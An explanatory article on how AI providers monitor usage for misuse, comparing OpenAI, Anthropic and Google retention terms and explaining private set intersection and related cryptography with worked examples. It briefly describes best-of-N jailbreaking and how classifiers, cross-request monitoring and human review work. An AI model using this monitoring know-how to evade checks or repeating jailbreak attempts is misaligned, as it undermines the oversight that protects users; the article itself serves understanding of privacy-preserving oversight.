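# Checking AI Usage for Misuse Without Keeping Records of Legitimate Users

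## What do AI companies record about their users, and why?

Companies that run large AI models forbid some uses and check their customers' activity for violations. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each have their own rules, which typically forbid fraud, hacking, help with biological weapons and sexual material involving children. A misuse check is any test of a customer, a request or a pattern of requests against such a rule. To make these checks possible, providers usually store every user's prompts (whatever the user types or uploads) and the model's responses for some weeks, run automated systems over them, and let a few employees read what those systems flag.

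Almost everything in a log of AI usage comes from people who have broken no rule. The log can include patient notes, draft contracts and source code, and someone can steal it, demand it in court or use it for another purpose. Cryptographers, hardware engineers and, more recently, AI companies have therefore looked for ways to find the few violators while keeping no records of everyone else. Some methods compare lists without revealing them, some run the check inside a sealed part of a processor, and some leave the log with the customer. How much these methods would help depends on what companies keep today.

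### How providers look for misuse

Software does the first sorting. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A classifier is a model that scores text or images, for example on how likely they are to concern malware. A reasoning model analyzes content and its context at more length before classifying it. Hash-matching computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images, and a blocklist is a list of forbidden items. Reports from users and outsiders supplement the software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the same combination of proactive detection and user reports.

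Some of these checks act immediately and need no log. When a question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 touches on hacking, biology or chemistry, the company's safeguards can block it and pass it to a weaker model. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions by Anthropic's count, and that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests because Anthropic set them cautiously. A flag is the signal a check raises, right or wrong, and a harmless request that gets flagged is a false positive.

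Other evidence comes from accounts rather than individual messages. In February 2026 OpenAI closed accounts that it tied to romance scams, to Chinese law enforcement and to covert propaganda, including an attempt to discredit the Japanese prime minister. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that several account holders had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. A letter from an invented law firm reads much like one from a real firm, so an investigator would learn little from the letter alone. Stolen logins cause a similar problem, since the thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name.

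Human review follows automated screening. OpenAI, describing its work against child abuse material, says that its experts review content only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Reviewers supply the context that the software lacks, and OpenAI lists three outcomes: the activity breaks a rule or points to a risk of violence, it needs closer review, or it can be dropped. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, authorized employees confirm or correct the automated classification, and a project that keeps looking suspicious can go to manual review even without one clear violation.

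Penalties for misuse vary by company. Google starts with an email, moves on to usage limits and temporary suspension, and closes accounts as a last resort, with a right of appeal. OpenAI bans a user's other accounts along with the offending one, tries to stop the user from opening new ones, and refers some cases to the police. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the next six months it banned 1.45 million, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about one appeal in thirty. The 1,700 overturned bans are a minimum count of the company's mistakes, because many people never appeal and the company judges the appeals itself.

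### Four kinds of record

A record here means anything a provider keeps after a request ends. If a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot what dose of a heart drug would kill an adult, the question and the answer are content. The time, the length of the exchange, the model and the network address are metadata. The pharmacist's name, employer and payment card are identity. If a classifier gives the exchange a score of 0.7 for "poisoning", that score is a derived signal. The provider computes it from the content and can keep it after deleting the content.

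Companies differ in how they separate users' content from other records. OpenAI distinguishes "customer content" from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. It promises to store data in a region the customer chooses, but only the content is covered. It treats classifier outputs as a kind of metadata and keeps them in the same abuse logs as the prompts. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers whose prompts it has promised not to store. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of two years for the text of chats that its classifiers flag as violations and seven years for the scores, so a score could be kept for five years after the text that would explain it is deleted.

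Identity is often the least complete of the four. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its newest models, Anthropic withdrew them because a US government order restricted access by people who are not US nationals and the company could not sort its users by nationality. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity-security firm SecureAuth, explaining the total shutdown: "we don't actually know who's using a model". The models later returned, and customer identity checks have become a subject in their own right.

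"Keeping no records" can therefore mean several things. The weakest version, and the usual one in contracts, is that the provider stores no content. A stricter promise would also cover derived signals about legitimate users, and an even stricter one would cut every link between stored data and a person. The provider of a metered service has to keep some records to count usage and bill for it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises business buyers to ask separately about prompts, responses, logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals, and to ask who holds the encryption keys and which countries' authorities can access the machines.

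### What the companies keep now

OpenAI's terms for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, make the finest distinctions. By default, OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI also stores "application state", the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation, and keeps some of it until the customer deletes it.

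OpenAI lets approved customers choose between two restrictions on what it stores. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the abuse logs but still allows features that depend on storage. Zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing them, also excludes customer content from those logs and overrides any request to save a response for later. Customers with ZDR can still use features that have to store data, such as file uploads, and OpenAI keeps the data those features store. Under either restriction, the customer is responsible for its own users' conduct and takes over some of the policing.

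Both promises have limits. Under every arrangement, OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review. This is one of several exceptions based on law. OpenAI also reserves the right, on written notice, to make certain models ineligible for Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a particular customer. It may impose one form of retention, called Safety Retention, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation, but it does not store the rest of that customer's data. Another form, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, stores all the content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's machines and excludes human review unless the law requires it.

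Anthropic's default policy is similar. Its privacy page says it deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days, whereas Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. These statements are consistent only if 30 days is a maximum. The one substantive difference between the two companies' versions of zero data retention (ZDR) is how they treat flagged text. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years, even when the customer has a ZDR agreement. Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI discards flagged text along with the rest. Anthropic's arrangement is already a rough form of match-and-discard, in which a company compares data with a list or rule, keeps what matches and keeps nothing about the rest.

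Google's rules vary by product. When developers use the Gemini API directly, Google keeps their prompts, context and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. On Google Cloud, its service for larger organizations, Google's approach to its ordinary models is closer to match-and-discard. It logs prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, stores them for up to 90 days, and by default exempts customers who have negotiated a master agreement. For what it calls Google Frontier Models, currently one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Automated systems then turn them into "anonymized shingles" (short runs of consecutive words or characters, useful for spotting near-copies) and analyze patterns of use.

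Google describes that last kind of log as meeting ZDR standards for customers with master agreements, because it sits inside the customer's own environment and Google has no right to have people read it. "Zero" here refers to what Google's staff can see, as the prompts are still stored for a month. For third-party models that Google Cloud resells and labels "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the model's maker has approved the project for ZDR.

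| Arrangement | Content kept for abuse monitoring when nothing raises a flag | Content that raises a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | None | None, except suspected child abuse images |
| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | None | OpenAI may keep and read it |
| Anthropic API, standard terms | 30 days at most | Up to 2 years |
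| Anthropic API, ZDR | None | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic's most capable models, default since June 2026 | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | Staff may read it |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models, standard online terms | None | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | Up to 30 days | Staff may read it |

These terms are for developers and businesses, and people with ordinary chatbot subscriptions have fewer choices. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats on its Free, Pro and Max plans until the user deletes them, then removes them from its back-end systems within 30 days. If the user lets Anthropic train on the chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. The two- and seven-year limits for flagged material also apply. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy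 Policy*, the choice about training applies to consumer plans but not to business or API accounts. Anthropic does not offer ZDR to consumers, and OpenAI likewise excludes its Free, Go, Plus and Pro subscribers from its ZDR controls, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports.

A business account does not guarantee privacy for the people who use it. Anthropic's tools for corporate compliance departments keep a feed of account activity for six years and, by default, keep transcripts of some employees' sessions for the same period. Zero data retention (ZDR) protects an organization from its supplier, but an employee of that organization may still leave a longer record than a private subscriber who deletes old chats.

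### The thirty-day rule and the reaction to it

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its best models. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, for approved partners only, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, for the general market. From that day it kept all prompts and outputs of "Mythos-class" models for 30 days on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. The rule made no noticeable difference to consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but it affected organizations with ZDR agreements. The day after the June release, Forrester's analysts told clients that the rule overrode those agreements and allowed no opt-out.

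Anthropic says it retains data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any one variant may look like a clumsy question, but a few hundred in an afternoon are clearly an attack. According to the same document, classifiers also need a long run of traffic to detect state espionage campaigns and data extortion. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of corporate customers' credentials, which the company finds hard to detect without comparing traffic with normal behavior.

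OpenAI agreed with its rival's diagnosis, though it had a commercial reason to dispute it. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing checks under ZDR evaluate each interaction individually, so they would not connect the two conversations.

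There is therefore a strong case for keeping some record across requests, but a weaker one for keeping this particular log. Anthropic names types of attack in both of its explanations but gives no count of attacks that a 30-day log caught and a shorter or less detailed one would have missed. The argument also doesn't establish who should hold the log or whether it has to contain the full text.

Anthropic limited who could read the retained data. Automated systems review it by default, a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The policy's wording has loosened since the summer. Under the original version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, staff could open a conversation only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's written request, and their tools prevented export, copying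 and downloading. The current version requires "a controlled access path", mentions a flag for potential harm as one example, and omits the sentence about export. Anthropic may not have changed its practice, but it now publicly commits to less. For customers who use the models through Google's cloud, Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's environment, but Google says customers must enable sharing it with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

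Business customers objected at once. Microsoft reportedly told employees that its lawyers were evaluating the new terms, which in effect restricted internal use of Fable 5. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who works closely with Anthropic as saying that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". In July Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir warned businesses that relying on the leading AI laboratories could cost them their proprietary knowledge. Their warning concerned training more than misuse monitoring, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both stated that they do not train on enterprise data. Nadella and Karp also run companies that sell competing AI products. Businesses still took the warning seriously, and some began to talk of "sovereign AI", which includes running open models on machines they control. The maker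 of an open model receives no data from a customer's own servers and cannot check for misuse there, so logging that drives customers to open models reduces how much use providers can monitor.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called its 30-day retention rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular" and a real risk to its business if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and on 19 August OpenAI reaffirmed ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated check across requests that is meant to keep the content out of its staff's reach. A day later, The Stack reported, a member of Anthropic's technical staff confirmed a plan to let customers hold the monitoring data. Anthropic soon announced this as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR until it was ready. By 23 November, enterprise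 customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). For everyone else, 30-day retention remains the default.

The fullest account of customers' objections comes from Anthropic, which was by then selling them a solution. Anthropic consulted more than 100 organizations, including the security chiefs of the largest US banks. These organizations were used to automated monitoring because they had long watched their own staff for insider threats, and they mainly wanted Anthropic's version to meet their regulators' standards. They objected to another outside company holding their sensitive data, which meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts. They also objected to outsiders reading it. Many worked under rules on who may see privileged legal papers, market-moving information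 or drug-safety reports, so only their own staff could review flags.

### Four tests for a check without records

Any scheme meant to catch misuse without a general log raises four questions: what the checker learns about innocent users, what data is kept, what misuse goes undetected, and whether outsiders can verify any of this.

A provider that keeps full logs can in principle learn everything its legitimate users send, even if its employees read very little of it. Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because the provider's machines still process each prompt in readable form and may keep the classifier's verdict. Keeping only flagged content can also expose many innocent users. Suppose that one request in 10,000 breaks a rule, and that a classifier flags 99 percent of those along with 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it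 will flag 99 abusive ones and about 1,000 legitimate ones. About nine in ten of the items the company kept would then come from innocent people, and under Anthropic's terms it could keep them for two years. These rates are invented, but any rare offense produces the same effect unless the classifier's false positive rate is extremely low.

A description of what a scheme stores should cover all four kinds of record, because a scheme might delete every prompt and still build up a file of suspicion scores on named people. It should also identify who holds the data and who holds the encryption keys. Google's abuse logs, for example, are not covered by the customer's own encryption keys, even when they are stored in the region or environment the customer chose.

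Once a provider understands a new attack, it can search its logs to see who used the attack last month. Without logs, it may never learn what its classifier missed. Deleting logs also makes wrongful bans harder to correct, because nobody at the company can reread the conversation. OpenAI's answer in Private Safety Processing is that customers keep their own copy and may choose to show it when they appeal. That helps a bank with a compliance department more than a student.

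The weakest part of current practice is verification. Deletion leaves nothing to inspect, so customers who want to confirm that a prompt is gone must rely on the contract, the provider's word and whatever an auditor was allowed to see. Anthropic's tamper-proof record of staff access constrains reviewers, but Anthropic operates it, and only eligible organizations can get their own access logs. Retention terms can also change. In June 2026, customers who had negotiated zero retention with Anthropic learned that it did not cover the newest models.

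## How can two lists be compared without revealing either?

The simplest misuse check compares an AI company's customer list with a list of people nobody should serve, held by a sanctions office, a police force, or a rival company that has just banned a fraud ring. The AI company wants to know who appears on both lists, but it does not want to reveal its customers. The other side often cannot share its list either, because a suspect who hears about it may come back under another name.

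In *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Watchlist* (2005), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney defined this problem for terrorism suspects. Hotels, airlines, car rental firms and schools each have records of people, and a central authority has a list of suspects. The authority should find out which records include its suspects without learning who else is in them or revealing its list to the organizations. Sweeney concluded that no solution existed at the time.

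### Why hashed names give people away

An obvious approach is for both sides to swap hashes, which are short fingerprints like those that providers compute for image files. The same name always gives the same hash, and running the hash function backwards is impractical. If two companies compare their hashed lists, the names they share appear as matching strings and the rest look like gibberish.

Whoever receives the hashes can recover most of the list without reversing the function, by hashing guesses and checking for matches. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and one graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Names and email addresses are nearly as easy to guess, because long lists of them circulate after data breaches. Mixing a secret phrase into each name before hashing stops outsiders from doing this, but it does not protect the two companies from each other,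 because both must know the phrase for their hashes to match.

Hashing can also fail to protect names that nobody could guess, because a person's hashes are the same at every organization. Sweeney examined ANNA, a 2003 proposal in which organizations would hash each name along with its likely misspellings and compare the resulting sets. An authority that saw one set at a hotel on Monday, an airline on Tuesday and a car rental desk on Friday could search credit card or loyalty card records for a named person with the same movements. Sweeney called this trail re-identification and concluded that ANNA offered "false privacy protection".

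### Two secret exponents

Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing about the other items. In many versions, only one party learns the answer. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic method, which is older than the name, to papers by Meadows in 1986 and by Huberman, Franklin and Hogg in 1999. The method uses the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public line.

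Each party scrambles every item with its own secret, using an operation that gives the same final result whichever party goes first. Neither party can complete the scrambling alone, so neither can test guesses as it could with plain hashes.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 47, which keeps only the remainder after division by 47. The hash function assigns every name to one of the 23 nonzero squares modulo 47. Each party scrambles numbers by raising them to a secret power, which is 5 for the provider and 7 for the list holder.

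1. Both sides hash their entries. The provider's two customers become 2 and 8. The list holder's two banned entries become 8 and 21, so one customer is on the list, though neither side knows it yet.
2. The provider raises its numbers to the 5th power and sends the results. 2 becomes 32. 8 becomes 32,768, which leaves 9.
3. The list holder raises 32 and 9 to the 7th power, gets 7 and 14, and returns them in the same order.
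4. The list holder also raises its own entries to the 7th power, gets 12 and 37, and sends them in random order.
5. The provider raises 12 and 37 to the 5th power and gets 14 and 16.

The provider now compares 7 and 14 with 14 and 16. Only 14 matches, and it came back in second place, so the provider's second customer is banned. All the provider knows about the other banned entry is that it scrambles to 16, which it cannot trace to a name. The list holder has seen 32 and 9 and learns whether anything matched only if the provider reports it. If the list holder is meant to get the answer instead, the two swap roles.

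The method works because raising a number to the 5th power and then the 7th gives its 35th power, and so does the reverse order. The hash function produces only squares, of which there are 23. Because 23 is prime, raising the squares to any power from 1 to 22 only rearranges them, so two customers with different squares never end up with the same number. If the hash function used all 46 nonzero numbers, scrambling would turn squares into squares and non-squares into non-squares. The list holder could then quickly rule out half of all guesses about each customer.

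### Who could break it

Suppose the list holder tries to identify the customers behind the 32 and 9 it received. It can't rule out any customer from 32 alone, because every square except 1 becomes 32 under some power. The pair reveals more. Modulo 47, 8 is the cube of 2, and raising both hashes to the same secret power preserves that relation, so 9 is the cube of 32. A list holder who suspects that the customers hash to 2 and 8 can therefore check the guess without knowing the secret power, 5.

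With 23 elements, anyone can find such relations on paper. Real systems use groups with around 10^76 elements, usually built from elliptic curves, and no published method can find the relations in a feasible time on today's computers. The protocol's security depends on this remaining infeasible, which cryptographers call the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. The hash function must also scatter names unpredictably over the group. If it hashed each name to a known power of 2, everyone would know the relations between the names in advance and could test guesses again. A large quantum computer would break the assumption, so a list holder that saved today's scrambled numbers might be able to identify the customers years later.

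The provider should choose a new exponent for every run, so that the same customer has a different number each time and the list holder cannot track customers from one run to the next. Reusing an exponent to save time brings back the weakness that Sweeney found in ANNA.

All this protects each side from a semi-honest partner, one that follows the instructions but studies everything it receives. Badrinarayanan, Kumaresan and colleagues argue in *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-sized Sets* that assuming a semi-honest partner suits companies that already have agreements with each other. Protocols need extra mechanisms to be secure against a malicious partner, which may send anything. In the example, a malicious list holder could return random numbers in step 3 to conceal the match.

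### Scrambling an item without seeing it

The exponent method processes both lists in full for every comparison. A company that checks new customers as they sign up can instead do most of the computation only once by using an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). An OPRF scrambles an input with a secret key, without the key holder seeing the input or the party supplying the input seeing the key.

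With the same numbers, suppose the list holder's key is the power 7. It sends its scrambled entries, 12 and 37, to the provider once. When the customer who hashes to 8 signs up, the provider picks a throwaway power, say 3, and sends 8 cubed, which leaves 42. The list holder raises 42 to the 7th power and returns 36. The provider then removes its own scrambling by raising 36 to the 8th power, which undoes the cubing because 3 times 8 is one more than 23. The result is 12, the first number on the scrambled list. The customer who hashes to 2 would come out as 34, which is not on the list. The list holder sees neither customer's hash, and it can answer later queries without using its list again. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, uses a more elaborate scheme of this kind.

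The drawback of reuse is that the provider keeps the scrambled list and can test any name, customer or not, by sending one more query. The list holder cannot see what the queries contain, so it can only limit how many it answers.

Raising huge numbers to powers is slower than hashing, so fast protocols mostly use hashes. Ling and colleagues use oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives one, without the first party learning which. The provider draws 128 pairs of random keys, and the list holder obtains one key from each pair. For every customer and every pair, the provider hashes the customer with both keys, takes one bit from each hash and records whether the two bits differ. It packs these results into a table that gives the right 128 bits for each customer and random-looking bits for anyone else, then sends it to the list holder.

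The list holder hashes each banned entry with the keys it has. Wherever it has the second key of a pair, it uses the table to correct the bit to what the first key would have given. If the entry is also a customer, all 128 corrections are right, and the list holder gets the string the provider can compute from its own first keys. Otherwise, the result is garbage. The list holder sends scrambled versions of its strings, and the provider looks for the ones it recognizes but cannot read the others. The list holder learns nothing from the table, because the table looks random to anyone with only one key from each pair.

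Researchers still build new protocols around the OPRF. *Just-in-Time-OPRFs and a Modular Framework for Fast Private Set Intersection* (Bellare, Ranjan and Riepel, 2026) gives a general way to construct PSI from a variant of the OPRF.

### One customer against millions of entries

A sign-up check compares one person, or a few hundred, with a list that may have millions of entries. An OPRF can do this, but the provider must first download the entire scrambled list, and must download it again whenever the key changes. For 17 million entries, each download is roughly 256 megabytes.

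Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, avoids the download. The provider encrypts the customer's number and sends it to the list holder. Without decrypting it, the list holder subtracts each list entry from that number, multiplies the differences together and multiplies the product by a random factor. The provider decrypts the result, and zero means a match. If the list contains 8 and 21, customer number 8 gives 0 times −13, which is 0. Customer number 2 gives −6 times −19, multiplied by the random factor, so the provider cannot work out how far 2 was from either entry. The list holder has to do a lot of computing, but little data is sent.

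Chielle and Maniatakos (2025) built a protocol with this kind of encryption in *Recurrent Private Set Intersection for Unbalanced Databases*, and Ling and colleagues compared it with their own general protocol. For 256 customers and 17 million entries, both took about a second on a fast connection. At 10 megabits per second, the encrypted protocol took 8 seconds and the general one took 206, because it sends about thirty times as much data. As the shorter list grows, the general protocol becomes the faster of the two. Ling and colleagues expect it to be the fastest option even on the slow connection once the longer list is less than 64 times the length of the shorter.

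*Labeled Private Set Intersection From Distributed Point Function* (2025) describes a protocol that can also return information with a match. It checks one item against 17 million entries in 1.19 seconds, and the querying party receives an entry's 32-byte label only if the item matches. For a ban list, the label could be a case number. Serving many companies at once is harder. Sun, Katz and colleagues point out that existing protocols for one large server and many small clients either assume that everyone follows the rules or make the server start from scratch for every client.

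### Revealing only how many match

Sometimes the number of matches is enough. A regulator might want to know how many sanctioned firms a cloud company serves before deciding whether to ask for names. The exponent method can reveal only this number if the list holder shuffles its replies in step 3, so that the provider gets 14 and 7 in random order. The provider still sees that one number matches but can't tell which customer it belongs to.

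Ling and colleagues use a different protocol, which arranges the lists in slots. In each slot, the two parties end up with a pair of numbers that are equal only if the slot contains a match. The parties then add up the matches by secure multi-party computation (MPC), a joint calculation in which no party sees the others' inputs. This reveals the total but not the partial results. Ling and colleagues prove this version secure only against semi-honest partners, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

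Sharing just the number of matches protects people only when the lists are long. Someone who submits a list with one name and gets a count of one learns that the person is a customer.

### How long it takes

Kamara, Mohassel and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-Element Sets* (2013) that the most efficient protocols handled only a few thousand items. Protocols have since improved so quickly that computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to comparing exact lists.

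| Comparison | Protocol | Hardware | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million items against 1 million | Ling and colleagues | One laptop | 0.74 seconds | 30 MB |
| Same, secure against a malicious partner | Ling and colleagues | One laptop | 0.76 seconds | 36 MB |
| Same, revealing only the count | Ling and colleagues | One laptop | 3.4 seconds | 209 MB |
| 256 items against 17 million | Chielle and Maniatakos, as timed by Ling and colleagues | One laptop | 1.07 seconds, after a one-time preparation | 9 MB |
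| 1 billion items against 1 billion | Badrinarayanan and colleagues | Two clusters of six servers | 83 minutes | About 80 to 120 GB |

The laptop had a 2020 Intel i7 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, and its times assume a fast local network. Comparing two lists of a million items takes 0.74 seconds on that network, 3.3 seconds on a 100-megabit connection, and 26 seconds on a 10-megabit connection. The older exponent method takes tens of seconds for lists of that size, which is still tolerable for a nightly check.

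The billion-item run came from Visa's research group. An earlier attempt by other researchers, on two servers, had taken 34.2 hours. The Visa team scrambled the items, split them into 2,048 bins and compared the bins in parallel. Unequal bins would have revealed something about how a party's items were distributed, so the team padded them to equal size with dummy entries. Each server had eight virtual processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. The figure for data sent is an estimate based on the team's formula, which gives about 82 bytes per item, but a run with 100 million items sent 12 gigabytes, or about 120 bytes per item. In that smaller run, the private comparison took at most 77 percent longer than an ordinary, insecure one across the same two clusters.

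At the laptop's rate, a billion items would take about 15 minutes and 30 gigabytes of traffic, but the lists would not fit in its memory. Memory was also the main obstacle Badrinarayanan and colleagues identified in the older protocols.

### Names that almost match

Every protocol so far finds only exact matches. "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" have different hashes, so they don't match, but two different people called John Smith do. Sweeney listed false matches as one of the two main difficulties of the watchlist problem, and encryption does not reduce them. If a list contains a common name without a date of birth, PSI will flag other people with that name. Companies can add spelling variants to the list, as ANNA did, or compare passport and company registration numbers instead of names.

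Finding similar items takes far more computation than finding identical ones. *Privacy Preserving Surveillance from Fuzzy Labeled Private Set Intersection* (Uzun, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that turns each face scan into 64 fragments, chosen so that two scans of the same person will probably share at least two exactly, and then runs an exact comparison on the fragments. One query against a million records took about 1.5 seconds and 41 megabytes on a cloud machine with 72 virtual cores, twice as long as Ling's laptop takes to compare a million items for exact matches.

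Images are even harder to compare. Hua, Namavari and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing*, cite a protocol that took 27.5 seconds to check one picture against a million and missed almost 17 percent of slightly altered pictures. Their own method gives up a little privacy for speed. The user's device sends a partial, deliberately noisy fingerprint, the server uses it to narrow its database to about 9 percent, and the private comparison runs only on that part, which makes checks at least 29 times faster. To test how much the partial fingerprint reveals, Hua and colleagues used it to guess whether a user had received a particular picture, and fewer than half of their positive guesses were right. Apple's plan to scan photos for child abuse material instead used fingerprints designed to be identical for most similar images.

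### What the comparison still gives away

Each party learns the length of the other's list. This alone may be reason for a company that keeps its customer numbers secret to refuse the comparison. Badrinarayanan and colleagues mention protocols that hide the length, and a party can also pad its list with dummy entries up to a round number.

The matches reveal something about both sides. When the provider learns that a customer is on a police list, it has learned one entry of that list. It might tell the customer, or close the account so abruptly that the customer can guess. Once private set intersection (PSI) has revealed the matches, only a contract or a law can govern how they are used.

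The most serious leak arises because each party chooses its own list. A provider that wants to see a secret watchlist can add ten million names from a leaked database to its "customers", and every banned person among them will come back as a match after a few seconds of computing. The risk to users is worse if the list holder gets the answers, because a police officer can add a journalist or a former spouse to the list and find out whether that person uses the service. Security against malicious partners does not prevent either attack, because it guarantees only that cheaters learn no more than they could by submitting a list of their choice.

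The declared size of the list limits the damage as long as the protocol enforces it. *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, by Han, Kim and colleagues, identifies a flaw in the security proof of a leading protocol and demonstrates practical attacks. A dishonest party could pack more entries into the table it sends than it had declared, and so test more names than the other side had agreed to. Ling and colleagues defend against this by having the other party choose a random number during each run, which makes it useless to prepare the overfull table in advance. Han and colleagues had also suggested a time limit, but Ling and colleagues consider it unworkable because any reasonable limit would be longer than the protocol takes to run. Preventing someone from listing people who do not belong on a list is a separate problem, and its solutions mostly involve signatures, auditors and courts.

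### Bank robbers and encrypted warrants

The proposal closest to a general match-and-discard policy concerned police work. Two men known as the High Country Bandits robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. After someone noticed one of them using a cell phone near a bank, the FBI obtained records of every phone that had contacted the towers near three of the robberies, about 150,000 numbers in all. One number appeared at all three places, and it led to the robbers. (Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* reports two matching numbers, one for each robber.) The FBI also had the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders, and no public procedure governed whether it deleted them, shared them or investigated them further.

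*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) showed how the FBI could have found the robbers' phone without seeing the other phones. The scheme raises numbers to secret powers, as in the example with 5 and 7, but divides the secret powers among several agencies. According to Quartz, these are the court that approves the search, the FBI and a legislative body that oversees surveillance.

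The phone records are stored encrypted in a repository. Each number has a randomized layer of encryption for every agency, so the same number looks different each time it appears and nobody can compare records. Once the agencies agree on a search, each in turn removes its own layer and raises the result to a temporary secret power. When the last agency has finished, the random layers are gone but the secret powers remain, so matching numbers look the same but are still unreadable. The agencies then find the numbers that appear in all three sets and remove the secret powers from only those.

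If the number of matches is suspiciously large, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody will ever be able to read the results. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*, an opinion piece in favor of the method, suggests that a judge set the maximum number of matches in the warrant. If the three robberies had coincided with three Justin Bieber concerts, thousands of fans would have matched, and the search would have stopped without naming any of them. A summary of the researchers' talk in USENIX's *Conference Reports* (2014) lists this limit as one of their five principles for lawful surveillance, along with public procedures, divided trust, eventual disclosure and accountability.

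The first version took 116.2 minutes for 150,000 numbers on three computers. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) cut this to 10.5 minutes by processing numbers in parallel on three cloud machines. It also extended the approach to a suspect's contacts. If everyone phones 30 people, 27,000 people are three steps from the suspect, and nearly all are irrelevant to the investigation. The protocol collected that many encrypted numbers in under two minutes. The agencies could then compare them with another encrypted set, such as a phone tower's records, and read only the numbers that appear in both.

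The security consultant Eleanor Saitta argued that the scheme in effect endorsed excessive surveillance, and that the government should limit its access instead of relying on cryptography that might one day fail. Ford replied that large collections of data were here to stay and that denying it was "living in a fantasy land". Saitta's objection has some force here, because the scheme still requires someone to store records of everybody, even if they are encrypted. It would also make searches easier to defend, and American investigators already made more than 9,000 requests for tower data in 2012. But the scheme would have been a clear improvement in the bandits' case, where the FBI got the records in readable form.

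A list can only catch people someone already knows about or, as with the bandits, people who were in the wrong places. Andrew Trask's *Safe crime detection* (2017) proposed replacing the list with a neural network that would use homomorphic encryption to look for signs of crime in encrypted data, without exposing the data or the network's workings. Trask's prototype detected spam, which showed that the calculation was possible, but crime is harder to detect than spam, and a false positive does more damage.

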